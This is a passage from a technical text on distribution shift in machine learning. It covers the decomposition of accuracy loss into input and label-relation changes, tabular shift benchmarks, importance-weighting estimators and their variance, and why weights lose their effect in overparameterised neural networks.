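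A few hundred target labels are often enough to measure how much accuracy a classifier has lost, even though they may be too few to train a new one. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), splits this loss into a part due to changes in P(x) and a part due to changes in P(y|x).

Let p(x) and q(x) be the source and target distributions of the inputs, and let eₛ(x) and eₜ(x) be the classifier's error rates on input x in the source and the target. Comparing eₛ(x) with eₜ(x) makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. DISDE therefore compares them on an artificial shared distribution:

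r(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both p and q are large, and close to zero where either is. The increase in error then splits into three parts, where E with a subscript is the average over that distribution of inputs:

| Part | Formula | Large when | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Eᵣ[eₛ] − Eₚ[eₛ] | the target has more of the inputs that were already hard in the source | reweight the source examples |
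| Changed labels | Eᵣ[eₜ − eₛ] | the classifier is wrong more often on the same inputs | collect target labels or missing variables |
| New inputs | E_q[eₜ] − Eᵣ[eₜ] | the errors fall on inputs that are rare or absent in the source | collect examples of those inputs |

The three parts add up to the target error minus the source error, because the intermediate averages cancel.

In the three-input example, the classifier is again the threshold rule that predicts 1 for A and 0 for B and C. This time P(y=1|x) for B also changes, from 0.2 in the source to 0.4 in the target.

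| Input | Source share | Target share | Shared distribution | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.227 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.545 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.227 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For B, pq/(p+q) is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. For both A and C, it is 0.05/0.6 = 0.083. Dividing the three values by their total, 0.367, gives the shared distribution.

The average error is 0.210 on the source. It rises to 0.314 when the inputs follow the shared distribution, to 0.423 when the target's error rates replace the source's, and to 0.570 when the inputs follow the target distribution. Of the increase of 36 percentage points, changes in the frequency of familiar inputs account for 10.4, changed labels for 10.9 and new inputs for 14.7.

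With real data p and q are unknown, but the source-against-target classifier can stand in for them. If it trains on equal numbers from both, its output π(x) estimates q/(p+q), the probability that input x came from the target. The procedure is then:

1. Measure the classifier's average loss on labelled source and target examples that it has not trained on. (Otherwise overfitting would look like a shift.)
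2. Train the source-against-target classifier to obtain π(x), with a correction if the samples differ in size.
3. Recalculate the average source loss with weight π(x) on each example, and the average target loss with weight 1 − π(x). Both samples now imitate the shared distribution.
4. Subtract each average from the next to obtain the three parts.

The result depends partly on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues also consider making r(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). With that choice, changed labels account for 13.3 points of the drop in the example rather than 10.9. They report that the choice made little difference to their qualitative conclusions, and they warn that the line between familiar and new inputs is somewhat arbitrary.

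Even when DISDE attributes much of the accuracy drop to changed labels, new labels may not restore the accuracy, because DISDE splits the drop and not the regret. In the example, the best prediction for B is still 0 in the target, but B's labels have become harder to predict, so no rule can recover the 10.9 points.

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. They left education out of the records, trained the classifier on West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE correctly attributed much of the loss to changed labels. When the researchers restored education to the records, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

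They also created two shifts in age. A classifier trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. Most of its loss in accuracy came from new inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely over-represented young people, more of the loss came from familiar inputs. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new training labels.

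The decomposition also works with learned features in place of x. Cai and colleagues applied it to DANN, a method that learns features whose distribution looks the same in the source and the target, on satellite photographs. DANN lost less accuracy than ordinary training to changes in the distribution of features but much more to changes in the relation between features and labels, so its target accuracy was no better. With the label y in place of x, the decomposition measures the loss due to a change in class proportions.

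*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed order for checking the possible causes of a drop in a credit scoring model's KS. The analyst first checks whether sampling noise could explain the drop, then removes the effect of new, discontinued or differently mixed loan products, and then reweights the older data to match the current inputs. The analyst attributes only the remaining drop to a possible change in P(y|x). Wang has tested the procedure only in simulations, but the order is sensible because it leaves rebuilding the model until last.

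### How often P(y|x) changes in real tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE on a large scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets: three from the US census, one of taxi rides and one of traffic accidents. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and calculated the DISDE decomposition for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

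Liu and colleagues report 169 source-target pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87.2% of them, changes in P(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 80%. It also gives 169 as the number of all pairs in the selected settings, one of which lost only 6.4 points, so it is unclear how many pairs the percentage covers. The pairs shown in detail nevertheless point the same way:

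| Task | Source → target | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to P(y∣x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
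| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | younger → older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how closely target accuracy follows source accuracy across models, where 1 means a perfect linear relation. The relation is strong in the two cases where P(x) changes most, and weaker where P(y|x) changes most. When P(y|x) has changed, a model's source accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its target accuracy.

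Missing variables probably explain why P(y|x) changes so often in tabular data, as it did when the hospital records left out sex. A census form leaves out much that affects a person's income, such as local wages and the cost of living. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the label. When its distribution changes, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change together. In one of the paper's simulations, y rises with x within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that y falls as x rises.

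Photographs leave out less of the information that determines the label. If a person can tell from the pixels alone that a picture shows a cat, the same picture should get the same label anywhere, unless the labelling is careless. This argument is strongest when people assign labels by looking at the image, and weaker for medical scans, where the label may come from a laboratory test or from doctors who follow different rules.

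TableShift's results seem to differ from WhyShift's. The accuracy drops in TableShift were associated with changes in class proportions, as described earlier, but showed no clear relation to changes in P(x) or P(y|x). Source and target accuracy were also strongly correlated across its 19 methods, at 0.81. However, that figure covers all the tasks together, and some tasks are easier than others in both source and target, whereas the R² values in WhyShift compare models on a single shift.

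A missing variable could produce both sets of results. If people with the same age, education and job are less likely to earn $50,000 in Puerto Rico than in California, P(y|x) has changed, and P(y) will usually change with it. DISDE attributes the resulting loss to the change in P(y|x), while in a correlation with class proportions it shows up as a change in P(y). A missing variable might also explain why methods designed for changes in class balance did not close the gap in TableShift, since they do not correct for a change in P(y|x).

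In both benchmarks, better algorithms alone rarely solved the problem. In TableShift, no method consistently beat well-tuned tree ensembles such as XGBoost, and methods designed for robustness narrowed the accuracy gap between source and target mainly by lowering source accuracy. In WhyShift, tree ensembles did well on six of the seven targets, but their accuracy dropped about as much as other methods' did.

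### Responding to a change in P(y|x)

When P(y|x) has changed, the source labels are wrong for some target inputs, and the remedy is to identify those inputs. Liu and colleagues train one model on the source and another on the target, both weighted towards the shared distribution. They then fit a small decision tree that predicts where the two models disagree most. Each branch is a readable rule, so an analyst can see which people the change affects.

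For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated women aged 31 or over who worked roughly 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues then added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. For the five types of model they tried, examples from this group improved accuracy more than examples drawn at random. They present this as a preliminary illustration. The method also needs more than those 250 labels, because finding the group takes labelled target examples, and the researchers had 4,000 examples from Puerto Rico and South Dakota.

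The occupations in the affected region depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, but the dataset did not record how well a person spoke English. Liu and colleagues therefore retrieved this variable from the original census survey. With it included, XGBoost's accuracy rose from about 72% to 80% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California. The same variable did not help significantly in South Dakota, so the variable has to be chosen for the target.

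Reddy and colleagues show that when a variable is missing, other variables that carry information about it can help, even if they do not cause the outcome. Language models may also provide such information, because they have learned facts about places and occupations that the table does not contain.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on 7,650 shifts between US states, drawn from three census tasks. They wrote each row as sentences, used a language model to turn the text into an embedding (a list of 4,096 numbers), and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases detected for each class, then averages over the classes.

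Without further training on the target, the embeddings gave mixed results on the 500 shifts in each task with the largest changes in P(y|x). They beat the same kind of network on the original table by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for moving house, but did worse for public health insurance. Training the network a little further on 32 labelled target examples added 5.4 points on the 500 insurance shifts. The average gain over all 2,550 shifts in that task was only 1.2 points, so the labels helped most where P(y|x) had changed most.

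Each target required 64 labels, because the researchers used 32 for further training and another 32 to choose the settings. When they used all 64 to choose the settings and skipped further training, results were clearly worse on the moving-house and insurance tasks, but only slightly worse on the income task. Adding background text about each state, from Wikipedia or GPT-4, helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

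Tabular foundation models train in advance on millions of artificial tables, then take a new table's labelled rows as input and predict the remaining rows without further training. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) generates the artificial tables from causal models whose relationships change gradually over time. The trained model uses the date of each row to extrapolate the trend. Its accuracy on later data was 0.736 on ten real datasets, compared with 0.712 for the strongest competitor, and 0.754 on eight artificial datasets, compared with 0.665. The impossibility results still hold, but the model has labelled data from several periods and assumes that past changes help predict future ones, an assumption that a sudden change of policy would break.

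Newer models are more accurate on ordinary tables, but less is known about how they handle shifts. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applied DISDE to one of them to separate the effects of changes in P(x) and P(y|x). In *TAFFY* (October 2026), Li, Song and colleagues built shifts into the training data. Half of their artificial tasks could mix data from up to four related environments that differed in P(x), P(y) or P(x|y). Their model had the best average rank on all 11 collections of datasets they tried, ahead of TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. In one comparison, adding the mixed environments improved its average rank from 2.40 to 2.17. These collections are general-purpose and do not test distribution shift, so the gain does not show how well the model copes when P(y|x) changes between its labelled rows and the rows it must predict.

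## Weighting training examples to correct covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the source labels are still right for the target inputs, but the source has too many examples of some inputs and too few of others. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. It multiplies the loss on each source example by an importance weight:

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

An input five times as common in the target as in the source then gets a weight of 5, and one a fifth as common gets a weight of 1/5. The standard reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

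### Why weighted source loss equals target loss

For inputs that take a finite number of values, the target risk of a classifier h is a sum:

Rₜ(h) = Σ Pₜ(x) Pₜ(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

Covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so the source's version can replace the target's:

Rₜ(h) = Σ Pₜ(x) Pₛ(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing by Pₛ(x) then gives

Rₜ(h) = Σ Pₛ(x) w(x) Pₛ(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) = Eₛ[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)]

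The final expression is an average over the source, so a weighted average of the loss on labelled source examples estimates the target risk without target labels.

In the three-input example, A, B and C have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the source and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in the target, so their weights are 0.2, 1 and 5. The threshold rule that predicts 1 only for A has a weighted loss of 0.01 + 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.49, and the rule that predicts 1 only for C has a weighted loss of 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.27. These losses equal the rules' target errors, so weighted training picks the rule for C, which has a target accuracy of 0.73 instead of 0.51.

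The derivation uses two conditions, the first of which is that P(y|x) stays the same between source and target. If doctors in Long Beach diagnose heart disease earlier than doctors in Budapest, weighting the Budapest records to match Long Beach's patients shows how the classifier would do in Long Beach if doctors there diagnosed the way Budapest's do. This is a serious limitation for tabular data, where WhyShift attributed most large accuracy drops mainly to changes in P(y|x). With some supervision from the target, an analyst can avoid this condition by weighting with Pₜ(x,y)/Pₛ(x,y), as Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) do in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*.

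The second condition is that the source support covers the target, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Otherwise Pₛ(x) is zero for some target inputs, and the weight would divide by it. If C never occurred in the source, the weighted loss would cover only A and B, which make up half of the target. The true weights would then average 0.5 over the source, rather than the 1 they average when the condition holds. An average below 1 would be a useful sign of missing inputs, but several of the estimators below force the average close to 1, which hides the gap.

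### Estimating the weights

The true distributions are unknown, so analysts estimate the weights from unlabelled source and target inputs. The most obvious way is to estimate Pₛ(x) and Pₜ(x) separately and divide the second by the first. Counting is enough when there are only three possible inputs, but density estimation is hard with dozens of variables, and *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* warns that the ratio of two such estimates tends to be poor. Errors in the denominator distort the ratio most. If the true source density at some input is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight doubles.

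A source-against-target classifier avoids estimating either density. Suppose it trains on nₛ source inputs and nₜ target inputs, and π(x) is its estimate of the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

π(x) / (1 − π(x)) = nₜ Pₜ(x) / (nₛ Pₛ(x))

so the weight is

w(x) = (nₛ/nₜ) · π(x) / (1 − π(x))

For input C and samples of equal size, π is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and the odds are 5, which is the correct weight. The classifier's probabilities must be accurate, which is a stronger requirement than predicting the right origin. If it outputs 0.99 instead of 0.98, the predicted origin is the same, but the weight rises from 49 to 99.

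Kernel mean matching (KMM) chooses the weights so that the weighted source resembles the target on average. Matching the mean of x alone would not be enough. If A, B and C sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, the target mean is 2.4. The true weights of 0.2, 1 and 5 reproduce this mean, but so do weights of 0, 1.5 and 4. KMM therefore matches the means of a large set of features K(x), which a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs, defines implicitly. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain that with a Gaussian kernel this amounts to matching all the moments of the two distributions. The weights β₁, …, βₙ minimise

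‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ K(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ K(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where the xᵢ are n source inputs and the x′ⱼ are m target inputs. Each weight must lie between 0 and a chosen maximum, and their average must be close to 1. Expanding the square leaves only similarities between pairs of inputs, so a standard quadratic optimiser can find the solution. But the result depends on the kernel's width and on the chosen maximum, neither of which the objective helps to set. KMM also yields a weight for each source input in the sample, with no formula for new ones.

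The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a function ŵ(x). It makes the reweighted source ŵ(x)Pₛ(x) as close as possible to Pₜ(x) in KL divergence:

Eₜ[log(Pₜ(x) / (ŵ(x)Pₛ(x)))]

Only ŵ is adjustable, so minimising this is the same as maximising the average of log ŵ(x) over the target inputs, subject to ŵ being non-negative and averaging 1 over the source inputs. An analyst can compare kernel widths by computing the same average on held-out target inputs. The method's weakness is that the logarithm allows one target input with an estimated weight near zero to dominate the objective.

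Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises the squared error of the weights over the source, Eₛ[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²]. This seems to require the unknown w, but expanding the square gives

Eₛ[ŵ(x)²] − 2Eₜ[ŵ(x)] + constant

because the source average of ŵ·w is the target average of ŵ. Both remaining averages are computable from samples. With a simple model for ŵ, the minimum comes from solving a set of linear equations, although some of the resulting weights may be negative. With a very flexible model, the objective is easy to exploit. Raising ŵ at a target input that has no source neighbours lowers the second term at no cost to the first.

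All these methods work poorly when the two distributions are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe one remedy, telescoping, which inserts a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, estimates the density ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results. A weight of 1,000, for example, becomes the product of three ratios of 10, each easier to estimate.

### What weighting costs in variance

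Even perfect weights have a price. In a sample of 1,000 source examples, about 100 are of type C, and those 100 carry half of the total weight. The estimate of the target risk then depends heavily on their labels. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / Eₛ[w(x)²]

If all the weights are 1, the effective sample size equals n. In the example, the second moment Eₛ[w²] is 0.5×0.04 + 0.4×1 + 0.1×25 = 2.92, so 1,000 source examples give an effective sample size of about 342.

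This is a rule of thumb, and the true equivalent number of labelled target examples depends on where a classifier makes its mistakes. For the rule that predicts 1 only for C, 1,000 weighted source examples estimate the target error as precisely as 375 labelled target examples would. For the rule that predicts 1 only for A, the equivalent is 136, because most of its errors fall on C, which is heavily weighted.

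In small samples, this can give the worse of these two rules the lower loss. With 50 source examples, the worse rule has the lower weighted loss in about one sample in eight, compared with about one in fifty for the ordinary loss if 50 labelled target examples were available.

The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. If the source is N(0,1) and the target is N(μ,1), the second moment of the weights, Eₛ[w²], is exp(μ²). A shift of one standard deviation therefore reduces 1,000 examples to an effective 368, and a shift of two reduces them to 18. If ten independent inputs each shift by one standard deviation, the second moment is exp(10), about 22,000, and the same 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of less than one. If the source and target are instead normal with the same mean, and the target's variance is at least twice the source's, the second moment is infinite,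 even though the source support covers the whole line.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this dependence on the second moment into a guarantee. Take a fixed classifier h, a loss between 0 and 1, and known weights that never exceed B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Rₜ(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 Eₛ[w²] ln(1/δ)/n)

where R̂(h) is the weighted average loss on n source examples. For the three-input example with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms are 0.010 and 0.132, so the target error is at most 14 points above the weighted estimate. Without a shift, the margin would be 8 points. The term with the largest weight shrinks faster as n grows, so in large samples the second moment matters more. Cortes and colleagues also proved a bound for unbounded weights that requires only a finite second moment, though its margin shrinks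 more slowly, roughly as n to the power −3/8 instead of −1/2.

An effective sample size calculated from the data can be too high. With 10 source examples, about a third of samples contain no C. In those samples, the remaining weights of 0.2 and 1 typically give an effective size of 6 or 7, although the correct figure is 3.4.

### Making the weights less extreme

Most remedies accept some bias in exchange for less variance. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit itself. Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed, raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, so that λ = 0 gives ordinary training and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Relative weights replace the source in the denominator with a mixture:

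Pₜ(x) / ((1 − α)Pₛ(x) + αPₜ(x))

These weights cannot exceed 1/α. The table shows each remedy applied to the three-input example. The last column gives the target accuracy of the threshold rule with the lowest weighted loss.

| Weights | A | B | C | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Full | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 342 | 0.73 |
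| Clipped at 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 598 | 0.73 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.24 | 718 | 0.51 |
| Relative, α = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 | 569 | 0.73 |

Clipping the weights at 2 does not reduce accuracy here, but with a limit below 1.33, training would again select the rule that performs best on the source data. Flattening the weights with a power below about 0.59 has the same effect. These thresholds depend on the labels and the model class, so the weights alone are not enough to determine how much flattening is safe. Practitioners commonly choose the power using Shimodaira's penalised-likelihood criterion or cross-validation with weighted errors.

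Analysts often combine the remedies. In *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026) use weights to fill in missing entries in a table. Suppose that some patients have no cholesterol reading, and that whether it is missing depends only on variables recorded for everyone, such as age. Patients with a reading are then the source, those without one are the target, and cholesterol has the same relation to the other variables in both groups. This is covariate shift, but the assumption about why readings are missing can be wrong. Shannon and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier that separates source from target, clip them at their 5th and 95th percentiles, and flatten them by raising them to a tuned power. In simulations, weighting consistently reduced root-mean-square error, but by only 3% on average.

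Relative weights can also serve as a stepping stone to the full ones. A true weight may have no upper limit. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x, the weight grows without bound as x approaches 0. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, deal with such cases in three steps:

1. Estimate the relative weight φ(x), which is bounded and usually smoother.
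2. Truncate the estimate at a limit that rises with the amount of unlabelled data.
3. Convert it back with w(x) = (1 − α)φ(x) / (1 − αφ(x)).

The truncation matters because the third step magnifies errors in large weights. With α = 0.5, for example, relative weights of 1.90 and 1.95 correspond to full weights of 19 and 39.

Liu, Fan and colleagues prove that regression with these estimated weights can learn almost as fast as with the true weights, provided that all moments of the weights are finite and there is enough unlabelled data. The amount needed depends on how smooth φ is. In the least smooth case they cover, the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution must grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. For a somewhat smoother φ, the exponent falls to 1.5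 and the requirement to about 32,000. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks: with enough unlabelled data, truncated estimates of unbounded weights can give nearly the same learning rate as bounded weights. Both results concern regression, and Liu, Fan and colleagues provide only proofs, so the size of the gain on real data remains an open question.

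Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, limit the source weights without introducing the bias of clipping. They do so by weighting the target as well. With a limit c, the source weight β(x) and the target weight α(x) are

β(x) = min(Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x), c) and α(x) = min(c Pₛ(x)/Pₜ(x), 1)

For every input, α(x)Pₜ(x) = β(x)Pₛ(x), so the weighted source matches the weighted target exactly, even where the supports don't overlap. With c = 2 in the three-input example, the source weights are 0.2, 1 and 2, the same as under clipping, and the target weights are 1, 1 and 0.4. C has a target weight of only 0.4 because the source provides too little evidence about it.

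The classifier then minimises its worst-case loss over all distributions that have the target's inputs and match the weighted source averages. Its predictions become less confident where α(x) is small and, where α(x) is near zero, close to uniform over the classes. Lowering the limit from B, the largest full weight, to B/√D improves the error bound as much as having D times as many examples. In the three-input example, lowering the limit from 5 to 2 corresponds to D = 6.25. However, that bound depends only on the largest weight. The second moment of the source weights falls by a smaller factor, from 2.92 to 0.82.

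Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared methods on 21 classification problems, 16 with artificial shifts and 5 with newsgroup posts from different periods. Double weighting had or tied for the lowest error on 17 of them, and relative weights did on the other four. Full weighting often did badly. On one problem with blood donors, its error was 55%, against 29% for relative weights and 30% for double weighting. On the newsgroup posts, double weighting had errors of 11% to 22%, while every other method had 34% or more. The comparison on these datasets doesn't include a classifier trained without weights, so it doesn't measure how much any form of weighting improves on ERM.

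### When weighting is unnecessary

Weighting helped in the three-input example because no threshold rule can get all three inputs right. It would not help a rule that can choose a label for each input separately. Such a rule picks the majority label at each input, and giving every C example a weight of 5 does not change which label has the majority at C.

The same holds for any well-specified model, which is one whose model class contains the true P(y|x). Suppose training uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of −log p(y|x; θ). For each input x, the expected loss under θ exceeds the expected loss under the true parameters by the KL divergence between the two conditional distributions, which is never negative. The true parameters therefore minimise the risk on both the source and the target, as Tian (2024) points out in *Lecture 3*. They still minimise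 it when some inputs are weighted more than others. With enough data, weighted and unweighted training reach the same answer, and until then the weights only add variance.

A regression with one parameter shows how much weighting can increase the variance of an estimate. Let y = θx plus noise, with source inputs from N(0,1) and target inputs from N(μ,1). In large samples, the variance of the weighted estimate of θ is exp(μ²)(1 + 4μ²)/(1 + μ²)² times that of the unweighted estimate. This ratio is 3.4 for a shift of one standard deviation and 37 for a shift of two.

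Shimodaira proved that unweighted maximum likelihood is asymptotically the best of all weighted likelihood estimators when the model is well-specified. This left open whether it is also good in finite samples and whether a different kind of method could beat it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions. Once n passes a certain threshold, the excess target loss of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most of the order of

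Tr(Iₜ Iₛ⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. Iₛ and Iₜ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how precisely examples from each would determine the parameters. Without a shift, the trace is simply the number of parameters. It is large when target predictions depend on parameters about which the source examples say little. Ge and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

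Their theorem doesn't require bounded weights. In the regression example, an analyst could even learn θ from inputs between 0 and 1 and apply it to inputs between 1 and 2, relying entirely on the assumption that the line continues. The support condition fails completely in this case, so importance weights do not exist.

If the model is misspecified, ordinary training can produce a model that fits the training distribution but performs poorly on the test distribution, however much training data is available. Ge and colleagues show that weighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal in certain worst cases in this setting, provided that the weights are bounded.

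Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately well-specified, which would make weighting unnecessary in many applications. But their theorem applies to models with a fixed number of parameters and a sample large enough for that number, and very flexible models can behave differently. They cite earlier work on kernel regression, where an unweighted fit can be provably suboptimal under covariate shift, while a fit with truncated weights is optimal if the weights have a finite second moment.

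### Averaging over different strengths of weighting

An analyst rarely knows how badly a model is misspecified. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, therefore average 11 linear regressions, one for each power λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, instead of choosing a single λ. They use labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs to set each fit's share, with a criterion that penalises both estimated variance and distance from the fully weighted fit, which is roughly unbiased. If the model is misspecified, the target error of this average approaches that of the best possible average of the 11 fits. If the model is well-specified and the variance penalty grows with the sample, the unweighted fit's share approaches 100%.

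In simulations with a misspecified linear model and 50 to 200 labelled examples, training without weights was hard to improve on when the sample was small and the labels were noisy. As the noise decreased, the model's bias became the main source of error, and stronger weighting did better. The averaged fit stayed competitive throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also used labelled records of United States births in 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024 from facts such as the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. They estimated the importance weights with KLIEP from 1,000 unlabelled records from 2024. The table shows how far each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same sample, averaged over 1,000 samples, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

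| Labelled births | No weights | Full weights | Clipped at the 90th percentile | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping barely helped. Averaging did best each time, but the differences were small. Even with 50 births, the errors from full weighting and no weighting differed by only 0.003 squared kilograms. P(y|x) may also have changed between 2016 and 2024, and none of these methods would correct for that.

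### Weighting only on inputs that matter

Some of the variance comes from inputs unrelated to the label. In the earlier example of two hospitals that record height in different units, all the Budapest patients get zero weight, even if height is irrelevant to heart disease.

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much irrelevant inputs increase the excess risk of weighted training in less extreme cases. In their model, each input is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source, and its target density is tilted by an amount τ between −1 and 1. Only one input affects the label. For a predictor that predicts the same probability for every example, each irrelevant input multiplies the excess risk by 1 + τ²/3 in large samples, even though the weights are correct. With τ = 0.9, the factor is 1.27 for one irrelevant input and about 11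 for ten.

Jiao and colleagues therefore train a network to compress each input into a few features that predict the label. They then estimate the weights from those features alone and use these weights to train the final classifier. If the features keep all the information about the label, the new weight is the average of the original weights over source inputs with the same features. Averaging removes irrelevant variation in the weights and leaves the expected weighted loss unchanged. If the features lose some of that information, P(y|features) can differ between source and target, which biases the weighted loss.

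This method was more accurate than three variants of it on all six datasets tested. On one artificial dataset, accuracy with the learned features was 84.8% without weights. Weights based on those features raised it to 91.1%, while weights based on the original inputs lowered it to 81.6%. The differences were much smaller on Office-Caltech, a collection of photographs of objects from four sources, where accuracy was 66.7% without weights, 68.9% with weights based on the learned features and 67.2% with weights based on the original inputs.

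Jiao and colleagues also tried networks that had already learned features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each test trained on three of the four Office-Caltech sources and used the remaining one as the target. Ordinary training beat their method on three of the four targets, by 10 to 17 points. On the other target, their method scored 100% and ordinary training scored 91.5%. The two procedures also learn features differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

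## Why weights lose their effect in neural networks

Weights matter when a model cannot fit every training example, as with the threshold rules, because they affect which examples it gets wrong. A large neural network is usually overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than training examples, and it can fit every example, including mislabelled ones.

### The effect fades during training

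Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They weighted either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the training data (epochs). Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the networks labelled as dogs. By the end, this share had no clear relation to the weights.

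Networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. For each of 17 weightings, Byrd and Lipton took the majority vote of nine networks that differed only in their random starting values. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on the label of a test image. When only the starting values differed, 78% of the networks agreed. Majority votes vary less than single networks' predictions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

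With clean labels, this fading may be harmless, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on how the classes are weighted. Byrd and Lipton therefore also flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. A cat photograph then has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so if dogs get more than 19 times the weight of cats, labelling every photograph "dog" minimises the expected weighted loss. The weights still had little effect, because the networks could memorise the flipped labels.

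Discarding examples, unlike weighting them, had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of one class's training examples, the trained networks assigned fewer test images to that class, and weighting the remaining examples to compensate did not restore the balance. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of weights on CIFAR-10 fades with training.

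### Why growing margins cancel the weights

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of θ·x, where θ contains its parameters. The margin m = y(θ·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is almost exactly e^(−m) when m is large. A weight w then acts as a shift in the margin:

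w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting 5.5 from the margin.

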